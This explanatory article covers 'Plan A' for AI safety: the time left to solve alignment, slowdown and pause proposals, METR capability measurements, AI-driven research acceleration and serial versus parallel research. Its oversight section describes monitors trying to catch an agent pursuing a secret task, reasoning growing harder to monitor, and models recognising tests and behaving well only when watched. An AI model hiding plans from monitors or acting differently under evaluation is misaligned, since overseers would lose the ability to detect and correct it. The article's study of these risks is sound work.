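# Plan A for AI safety: solving alignment in limited time, and what a slowdown in AI progress would change

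## What Plan A is and why it depends on time

AI safety is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. Much of the field works on the risk that developers will build systems more capable than any person and be unable to control them. Plan A, in the broad sense, is to learn how to make AI systems pursue the right goals before then, while people can still check what the systems do and correct them. The faster AI improves, the less time researchers have to do this. Some researchers conclude that governments should slow AI progress, and since July 2026 "Plan A" has also been the name of a specific proposal for doing so.

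### Alignment, oversight and superintelligence

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, even when nobody can check. *Oversight* is people's ability to judge what an AI system does and to correct or stop it. While oversight works, an alignment failure is usually survivable because someone notices the bad behaviour and the developers retrain the system or switch it off.

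Suppose a shop owner asks an AI system for a short program that sorts customers by surname. A programmer can read the code in a few minutes and run it on a sample list to check that the names come out in order. Now suppose a far more capable system writes all the software for a national bank from scratch. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) describes a similar case, in which a model writes millions of lines of novel and possibly dangerous code that even experts would find very hard to understand. Programmers could still test the bank's software, but a test covers only what the tester thought of, and a flaw that does nothing until a certain date would not show up in any test run before then.

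This matters because the usual methods of alignment depend on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's answers, and training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. If people cannot tell good work from work that merely looks good, the training rewards both. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI argued that people will not be able to reliably supervise *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, so methods that depend on supervision will not work for it. The company set up a team to find methods that would work, promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and gave itself four years, until July 2027. This was a version of Plan A in the broad sense.

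### The argument, step by step

Written out, the strategy rests on a short chain of claims:

1. AI systems keep becoming more capable.
2. People can oversee them up to some level of capability and not much beyond it.
3. Past that level, good behaviour depends on the goals the systems actually have, since nobody can reliably catch and correct bad behaviour.
4. So researchers must solve alignment before developers pass that level.

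Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here for himself, has a simple model of the same idea. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), he gives each developer a "capability frontier", the most powerful systems it has built, and a "safety range", the most powerful systems it could build safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety research extends the range, risk evaluation shows where it ends, and what Carlsmith calls capability restraint keeps the developer from going past that limit in the meantime. He compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime give off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely and a weak flashlight for spotting it, but these only help if the explorers can stand still while the lamp melts the slime.

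Carlsmith acknowledges that the model treats capability as a single quantity and leaves out competing developers. A system's code might become too advanced for its overseers to evaluate while doctors can still judge its medical advice, so oversight will probably fail in some areas before others. The danger also remains if a careful company stays within its own safety range but a competitor does not. Under Plan A, the least careful developer near the frontier can therefore set the deadline for everyone.

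People reject the chain at different points. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), does not believe that superintelligence would bring anything close to unlimited power, and finds scenarios that assume it would implausible. If he is right, there may be nothing for Plan A to prevent. Mowshowitz expects superintelligence soon, but he grants that anyone who does not expect it should oppose a costly slowdown. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours halting AI development, thinks people who work on alignment with the help of AI systems will probably settle on wrong answers. If he is right, the danger is real, and extra time spent that way may not remove it.

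A plan can also fail because it needs too many things to go right. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists eight conditions behind Google's April 2025 safety plan and points out that one false condition would make the whole plan fail, even if each is likely to be true. The broad Plan A has at least two such conditions, that the research succeeds and that it does so in time.

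### The window and the slack

The *window* is the time left before AI systems are too capable for people to oversee with the methods then available. *Slack* is the window minus the time alignment research needs. If the window is six years and the research needs four, slack is two years, which is enough time to recover from one or two failed approaches. If the research needs nine years, slack is minus three years and the plan fails, even if the work looked promising.

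Nobody knows either number, and the research time is partly a choice, because it depends on how sure people want to be. OpenAI said in 2023 that solving the problem includes producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog accepts a lower standard and proposes about six safeguards, or "bumpers", arranged so that no system in the relevant range of capability can defeat all of them at once. The post admits that this largely gives up on principled arguments for safety that would justify high confidence, and that repeated trial and error against the same tests will tend to undermine them. It defends the approach on the grounds that nothing better is available if capabilities keep improving as fast as expected.

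So a short window does harm even before it closes, because it pushes researchers to accept more risk in exchange for work they can finish quickly. Two people who agree on the length of the window can still disagree about how much slack it leaves, because one would accept the bumpers and the other wants something closer to proof.

### Why the window ends at a capability level

The deadline for solving alignment depends on how capable AI systems are rather than on the calendar, because oversight fails when they do work that people cannot check. *The Checklist*, an essay on what success at AI safety would involve, therefore arranges its tasks by stage of capability. At the last stage, AI systems take enormously consequential actions faster than people can follow and by means that people struggle to understand. Developers who have not decisively solved the core safety problems by then are unlikely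 to recover from a major mistake. *The Checklist* acknowledges that this scheme assumes a fairly predictable relation between capability and risk.

Suppose that, on a made-up scale of AI capability, oversight fails at 100 points and the best systems today are at 60. If they gain ten points a year, the window for solving alignment is four years, but if they gain twenty, it is only two. Alignment research that needs three years would finish a year early in the first case and a year late in the second, even though the researchers did the same work. General progress in AI can therefore make Plan A fail, since a new training method shortens the window even if it has nothing to do with safety.

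The level at which oversight fails can also change. OpenAI's 2023 programme included using AI systems to help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. If that succeeds, people can oversee systems that they could not judge unaided. Raising the level or approaching it more slowly would therefore lengthen the window.

### Slowdown, pause and ban

A *slowdown* lowers the rate of capability progress, while a *pause* stops it at a given level for a time. On the made-up scale, for example, a slowdown cuts progress from ten points a year to five, and a pause holds AI at 80 for three years before progress resumes. Under both, AI systems may eventually reach the level where oversight fails, and alignment research has to be ready by then.

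A permanent ban has a different aim. If nobody ever builds superintelligent AI, there is no deadline, and people have avoided the alignment problem without solving it. An indefinite shutdown falls between a pause and a ban. It lasts until some standard of safety or agreement is met, and its supporters may well want superintelligence eventually.

In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith prefers restraint in stages and warns against picturing restraint as one long pause, with rapid alignment progress during the pause and the old race before and after it. Developers would stop at each new level until they meet the safety standard for the next, and the standard could change as people learn more or as unapproved projects catch up. Researchers would keep working on real AI systems in the meantime, which he regards as the main purpose of the delay.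 He also stresses that even a delay that works perfectly has a downside, because people wait longer for whatever benefits safe advanced AI could bring, including protection against other catastrophes.

### The proposal called Plan A

The label began to take on its narrower meaning in October 2025, when Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* ranked strategies by how much political will they require. Safety researchers have less time and support with each plan down the list. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work. Under Plan B the US government secures one to three years, and under Plan C a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for this work. Plan D leaves the work to a small team with little support inside a company, and under Plan E there is almost no effort. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7%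 under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, but these are one person's estimates.

Greenblatt also co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario that its makers call "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The extra decade is meant for solving alignment, though Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that delay would also give society more time to prepare.

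The AI 2040 proposal combines a slowdown with a pause. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that both countries first raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate, then hold it for some years at about the level of the most gifted humans. Life outside the laboratories would still change quickly. By the mid-2030s, only 8% of Americans in the scenario have paid work, according to Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

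Someone can support the broad strategy and reject this proposal. OpenAI's 2023 four-year target, for example, involved no treaty or slowdown. Conversely, someone who cares mostly about job losses or concentrated power might want slower AI without much faith in alignment research.

### What slower progress has to achieve

A slowdown in AI progress may also slow alignment research, because alignment researchers study AI systems and increasingly use them as assistants. The research therefore probably doesn't take a fixed number of years. If it did, the case for a slowdown would be easy, because every year added to the window would be a spare year.

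*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), by one of the AI 2040 authors, argues that five well-used years can reduce the risk more than ten years at a low level of AI capability. It suggests that solving alignment well enough to avoid the worst outcomes might take hundreds or thousands of years of work at human speed, which large numbers of capable AI agents could do drastically faster. Findings may also fail to carry over from one kind of AI to the next. For example, most safety research from a long slowdown before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would have had to be thrown away. A slowdown that comes too early can also do harm, because it may use up the political will for a later one or let computing power pile up and make the eventual progress faster. The author still thinks a crude slowdown is probably better than none.

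Carlsmith agrees that AI systems could greatly speed up alignment research, but he thinks it still matters how long they have, even if they do most or all of the work. The disagreement is therefore about whether slower progress would lengthen the time available by more than it delays the research, a question that evidence can help answer. If a slowdown adds five years to the time available, it gains three years if the research takes two years longer, but nothing if the research takes five years longer.

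## Measurements of how fast capabilities are growing and whether oversight keeps up

How much a slowdown would help depends partly on how soon AI systems will become too capable for people to oversee. Researchers can measure how fast capabilities are growing, at least for some kinds of work, and by most measures growth has sped up since 2024. They know much less about the level of capability at which oversight would fail.

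### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measure of how fast AI capabilities are growing comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish two-hour tasks in much less time.

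METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve passes through 50%. The curve has the form

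p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is one half.

The horizon depends heavily on the choice of a 50% success rate. In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes, about eleven times shorter, at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph with a 50% bar does not address reliability at all, which he considers the main problem with these systems. His objection is a good reason not to give a model twelve-hour jobs just because its horizon is twelve hours. It matters less for measuring the speed of progress, since METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%.

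### The latest values and the doubling time

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4, released in March 2023, could do tasks that take a programmer about four minutes, and that GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025. It also gives METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

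To estimate a model's ability, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results put hardly any upper limit on its ability, and METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

METR has since added tasks to the test that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that would take a person about one working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months,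 according to The Information, as cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

Estimates of the doubling time differ mostly because they cover different periods. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days using data since 2024. Later estimates have mostly been about four months. The 89-day figure also predates METR's March correction of a mistake in its calculations.

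For models to do a month of work, or about 167 hours, the length of the tasks they can complete would have to double about 3.4 times from 16 hours, or about 2.1 times from a 40-hour week.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours to a working month | From 40 hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 14 months |

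The same starting point gives answers more than a year apart, depending on which trend continues. The calculation illustrates this sensitivity and doesn't predict when the window ends. Nobody has shown that oversight fails when models can do a month's work, and it could fail well before or well after that.

### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. The people METR times are new to the material, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are so unrealistic, and the group of human testers so small and unrepresentative, that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

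That objection to the trend goes too far. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. Horizons on those tasks also grew exponentially, though their lengths were very different.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a broader measure from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score for each model. Epoch AI fitted several curves to the history of four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures, including the ECI and METR's horizons, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

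Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam's rule of thumb, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4 points, which is close to METR's recent figures. The rule comes from the same models that METR tested, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

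Naam himself argues that none of this describes real work. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their staff's use of AI to calculate the length of research tasks on which models succeed 80% of the time. This is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons projected from the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He had expected some gap, because experts who know the material can be up to ten times faster than METR's testers, but not one this large. He also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections imply.

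The difference in level is hard to dismiss. The slower growth is less certain, because OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If they handed over harder work, the agents' success rates would understate the progress. The test horizons probably overstate what models can do unaided in a laboratory today, perhaps by a lot, and it is still unclear how fast models are improving at such work.

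### How AI research by AI systems shortens the window

All these projections assume that progress continues at a steady rate, but it may accelerate because AI companies increasingly use AI systems to develop the next ones. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the worry about this process, called recursive self-improvement (RSI): if a company gives its model much of the coding and experimental work, the next model arrives sooner and can do even more of the work, so each round leaves people less time to check a model before it helps build its successor.

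The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks this process into three stages, beginning with coding. The model extends METR's trend up to an "automated coder", a system that could replace a company's entire coding staff. Researchers can then set up experiments much faster, but they still have a limited supply of chips to run them on. Once chips are the bottleneck, further improvements in coding speed up research less and less.

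In the model's next stage, progress comes from research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A company whose AI systems have better taste makes more progress with the same chips. The stage ends when AI systems match the best human researcher and human researchers become obsolete.

From then on people no longer limit the pace, but progress may not explode. Each further gain takes more research effort as the easy ideas run out, though each gain also makes AI systems better at research. If their research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with no additional chips.

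A small calculation shows how much depends on whether doublings get faster or slower. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, the doublings take 12, 9.6, 7.7 months and so on, and any number of them takes less than 60 months in total. (In reality some physical limit would stop the series.) If each doubling instead takes 25% longer than the last, the tenth alone takes more than seven years.

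The window can shrink considerably without an explosion. On the earlier made-up scale, AI systems go from 60 points to 100 in four years. Suppose AI assistance doubles the pace after the first year, when the systems are at 70. They then cover the remaining 30 points in a year and a half, so the window is two and a half years instead of four. Alignment research that needs three years would finish six months late, unless the same assistance speeds it up too.

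The AI Futures Project admits that only some of the numbers in its model are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The model omits the use of AI to design and make better chips, which could speed up progress, and assumes, perhaps optimistically, that the supply of training data keeps pace with better algorithms. Its simulations range from superintelligence within months of AI matching the best researcher to an intelligence explosion that stalls until more computing power is available.

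### Signs that the loop has started

According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern" that could, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Both companies were describing their own products, and neither showed how much faster research goes as a result.

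METR looked for that in Anthropic's internal data, which it examined for eleven weeks between August and October. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main conclusion that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Earlier estimates were lower because they did not count models that Anthropic has not released. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in September, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5.

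The index could be rising faster for many reasons. METR is confident that Anthropic's progress did not come from faster growth in training compute. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though METR calls that figure uncertain.

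Outsiders cannot check this reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the details could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports that METR's staff also disagreed about parts of the evidence.

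Anthropic's acceleration has other possible explanations. Naam thinks much of it came from catching up with the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. OpenAI's figure of 16.4 points a year is only about 17% above Epoch's 14, although the two cover different periods. So Anthropic may well have doubled its own pace, but the whole frontier isn't necessarily moving twice as fast.

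Employees' impressions of their own productivity are of limited help. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported being around twelve times as productive with the company's best internal model, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. In a separate survey of technical workers, METR (2026) distinguishes the speed of work from its value. If a researcher makes ten charts in the time one used to take, but only one is worth having, chart-making is ten times faster and the project has gained very little.

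### Why the loop is not yet self-sustaining

The loop would sustain itself if AI systems could keep improving their successors without people supplying ideas and correcting the work. They are still some way from doing this. METR found that Anthropic's models mostly assist human researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on their own, but it saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

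OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that work can look complete and still need substantial human correction.

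Models' research taste seems to lag behind their coding. OpenAI's researchers in safety and in post-training, the later stages of a model's training, said that people had contributed all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra. However, one colleague who works on the earlier stages credited an agent with important suggestions. For one task in METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

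AI systems are still in the coding stage of the AI Futures Model, with some help from weak research taste. This fits with a speed-up of two times or less but does not guarantee that the speed-up will stay that low. METR found no significant bottleneck likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it said it was not confident and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. One OpenAI researcher still believed he had better judgement than the models but was not at all sure this would last.

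### Whether oversight keeps up

Far fewer researchers measure oversight than capabilities. The most direct attempt is *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), in which Joshua Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI system. They rate both sides on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below their opponent can expect to score about 9% of the points.

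Engels and colleagues used four games. In one, the overseer had to find a hidden flaw that the other side had planted in code, and in another it judged a debate. They also considered a chain of overseers, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. They estimated that even the best such chain would succeed across a 400-point gap 52% of the time in debate, but only about 10% of the time with the planted flaws. Success fell further as the gap grew.

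These games have clear winners, unlike most real oversight, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a company would catch a misbehaving system. The large difference between debate and planted flaws is more useful because it supports the expectation that oversight will fail in some areas well before others. It also suggests that oversight depends on the gap in capability between the overseer and the system, so a company might keep control of stronger systems if its trusted overseers improved at the same rate.

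In an experiment closer to practice, METR (2026) had an AI agent work on an ordinary software task while secretly pursuing another one. A second model, the monitor, read the agent's actions and tried to detect the secret task. Its accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. METR also measured how much reading the agent's written reasoning helped the monitor.

That reasoning is one of the few places where an overseer can see a plan before the system carries it out, and it may be becoming less informative. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task the model can do without writing down any reasoning. The answer is probably tasks that take a human 15 to 40 minutes, but Astra did too well on the test for a precise estimate. Before Astra, the same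 researchers had expected models to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If a system can do half an hour of human work without writing anything down, a monitor that relies on its written reasoning could miss a short plan altogether.

Tests of behaviour are also less reliable if a model can tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test, and its overseers would then overestimate their control over it.

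The amount of work to check is growing as well. The typical OpenAI researcher's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work for every day the researcher works, up from 0.5, according to iXBT. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. Nobody can read all of that work closely, so people check samples or rely on other AI systems to check it. OpenAI has put more people on safety, and the time its staff recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. That increase measures effort and does not show how many mistakes anyone caught.

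### What capability measures cannot show

A time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how hard the result is to check. A mathematical proof may take years to find, yet a computer can verify it in minutes if it is written in a suitable form. A change to a bank's software may take ten minutes to write but contain a flaw that experts need weeks to find. A model with a horizon of a thousand hours could therefore be safe to use for the proof, even if people were already unable to oversee a much weaker model's changes to the bank's software.

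METR's choice of tasks makes this worse. METR mostly needs tasks that a computer can score automatically, so its time horizons describe progress where checking is easiest. Measurements of open-ended work, where people most need good judgement to oversee an AI system, are newer and much sparser. If models are still weak at such work, people may have more time than the headline trend suggests. But even a model that is poor at designing research can produce plausible work that nobody can confidently reject.

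The measurements also come late. METR's study of Anthropic covered three internal models better than any the public had seen, so anyone following only released models would have missed much of the acceleration. To find out where oversight fails, researchers would have to test it directly on such internal models, for example by planting known faults in the models' work and counting how many the overseers find. A company could repeat the test with each new model and slow down when overseers began to find fewer of the faults.

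## Arguments about which alignment research a slowdown would help

An extra year to solve alignment would greatly help a mathematician who needs time to think, but would do little for an experimenter who is waiting for a better model. People who agree about how fast AI is improving can therefore still disagree about slowing it down, because they have different views of what alignment research mostly involves.

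### Serial and parallel research

*Parallel* work goes faster with more people. If a company wants to know how its chatbot behaved in ten thousand conversations, a hundred readers will finish about a hundred times faster than one. In *serial* work, each step depends on the one before, so adding researchers shortens it only a little. For example, mathematicians can't prove a theorem about a concept until someone has thought of the concept, and hiring fifty more of them may not make that happen any sooner.

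Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this distinction to AI in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). He expected FAI, or "friendly AI" (roughly what people now call aligned AI), to depend on mathematics and insight, above all on a theory of how a system could keep improving itself in a stable way. Developers who ignored safety could build a system from many separate pieces and rely more on computing power. A growing economy pays for more researchers of both kinds, but developers who ignore safety gain more from the extra researchers if their work is easier to divide. Yudkowsky concluded that slower growth was probably good for alignment, and said he would rather have a deadline of 2055 than 2035. He did not propose slowing the world economy, because he thought such attempts would achieve very little and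 many would be risky.

Nate Soares illustrated the idea with a numerical example in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). In his example, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split among many people working in parallel, in chunks of five years. The other 100 belong to four problems that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, is 26 years away, researchers can finish with a year to spare. But if someone completes all 900 parallel person-years and brings AGI two years closer in the process, AGI arrives a year before the four long problems can be solved.

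Soares was answering researchers who admit that their work speeds up AI but say that it helps alignment even more. He thinks their work usually advances parallel research but leaves less time for serial research, which is the bottleneck. In his view, observing how current systems behave is mostly parallel, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial. He points out that technical fields often build on subtly bad ideas until a new generation, trained in those ideas, finds better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years will not be enough, no matter how many people work on it.

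### How far the serial argument goes

The conclusion depends on the 25-year problems existing, and Soares's evidence for them comes mainly from the history of mathematics and physics. In the discussion below his note, one reader objected that such theoretical work is almost uniquely serial, and that engineering speeds up considerably in wartime. Another replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. A third asked whether building AGI has long serial problems of its own. If it does, researchers who only do parallel work on capabilities may not bring AGI much closer, in which case Soares's example overstates the harm their work does.

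The amount of time lost also matters. In Soares's example, it is two years. In early 2023, people arguing over whether research on reinforcement learning from human feedback had done more harm than good guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to sixteen weeks. Losing a few weeks would use up most of the slack only if there was hardly any to begin with, though many small accelerations could still add up to years.

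Another weakness of Yudkowsky's argument is that economic growth is a crude proxy for AI progress. Readers of *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* noted that a cold war between the United States and China would slow growth but speed up research with military uses. They also suggested that extra money might help alignment more than chip-making, because chip-makers were already well funded and had probably used up the easy gains. A recession could therefore cut the mathematician's funding without giving her much more time. A treaty limiting AI training would avoid this problem because it would slow capabilities without cutting her funding.

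In 2014, Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered when to do different kinds of work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. He accepted that deep research might need an early start because its stages, like the storeys of a skyscraper, have to be completed in order. But he was least certain of this consideration, and the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

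Ord weighed this against what he calls nearsightedness, which means that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, that other people would have done the work anyway, or that later tools make it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He recommended spending the next decade mainly on attracting people, building up skills and influence, and choosing a direction, and doing more of the direct research afterwards.

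That decade has passed, so even on Ord's reasoning a larger share of the effort should now go into direct research. He later also argued for starting some of it early, because if the danger arrives sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it by then and each piece of their work will matter more. But his essay also explains how researchers could waste much of the time that a slowdown gives them, by working on the wrong problems before they can tell which ones matter.

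### Research that needs better models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several reasons why safety researchers need the strongest available models. Some of the most serious problems, such as a system that successfully deceives its overseers, might only appear when AI is close to human ability. Some safety methods also fail on weak models. For example, debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides so that a person can judge the answer, is useless if the model can't argue. Researchers also have to watch how a method's effects change as models grow, and anyone trying to show that large models are dangerous will probably need large models.

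Before 2017, for example, many researchers thought reinforcement learning from human feedback was impractical because human judgements were costly, so they had little reason to study how it would fail. Some worked on alternatives that would be necessary only if the method needed far too much feedback. Experiments at OpenAI then showed that it worked with a practical amount, which let researchers study its real weaknesses. Defenders of this work argue that most of the effective safety research will happen once systems are much closer to being dangerous, because only those systems will show the failures that matter.

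Critics of an early pause draw a similar lesson from the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Alignment researchers then had no general-purpose AI system to study, and they worked on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments, much of which has little bearing on today's models. The failure of a few research programmes in a tiny field does not show that theory fails in general, but it does show that extra years are not enough without some way to find out that an idea is wrong.

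Anthropic's argument also justifies its own business. The company acknowledged in 2023 that safety research on frontier models involves a difficult trade-off, because it can speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and put safety research ahead of a public release. *The Checklist*, which is also written from a frontier developer's perspective, warns that a company can lose its ability to do safety research if it runs short of computing power, botches a major training run or misses a change in methods. Joshua Clymer's plan goes further by having a safety-minded developer scale up its models first and use that early period to prepare for later safety work.

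Soares imagines a conversation with a researcher who plans to advance AI now and stop at the brink, when there is a real artificial mind to study. He doubts there will be much time left by then. Several groups tend to make the same discovery at once, researchers publish their methods, thieves can steal what companies keep secret, and excited people will persuade themselves that it is fine to carry on. More researchers would join at that point, but they could only speed up work that can be done in parallel.

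The case for waiting has also weakened since 2023, because researchers now have far more capable models to study. *We're Not Ready* (2023), an essay about pauses and safety commitments by AI companies, argued that people could already learn a huge amount about alignment from the best systems of the day. It also said that catastrophic risks from a modest increase in scale were hard to rule out. Someone who opposed a slowdown in 2020 because there was nothing worth studying would need a different reason now, at least for research that studies existing models. Research that depends on AI systems doing most of the work may still have to wait.

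### A simple model of slack

The following model is an illustration with made-up numbers, and none of these writers uses it. It shows how both sides can be right about different research.

Let k be the pace of AI progress, where 1 is normal, 2 is twice as fast and ½ is half as fast. Let W be the window in years at the normal pace, and let Td be the wait in years, at the same pace, until models are good enough for the research to begin. Let Ts be the years of research that remain after that, a number that does not depend on k.

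At pace k the window closes after W/k years and the useful models arrive after Td/k years. If the research has to follow the wait, it finishes after Td/k + Ts years. Slack is therefore:

slack = W/k − (Td/k + Ts) = (W − Td)/k − Ts

W − Td is the stretch of AI progress between models useful for alignment research and models people can no longer oversee. A slowdown helps only if W is greater than Td, because otherwise there is no stretch to lengthen.

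| Years at normal pace | Slack at double pace | Slack at normal pace | Slack at half pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 3, Td = 1, Ts = 4 | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| W = 3, Td = 4, Ts = 1 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |

In the first row of the table, useful models arrive after one year and the research then takes four, so at the normal pace it finishes two years after the window closes. Halving the pace stretches the time between the models' arrival and the close of the window from two years to four, which is just enough. In general, the research finishes in time only if k is no greater than (W − Td)/Ts, which is one half here.

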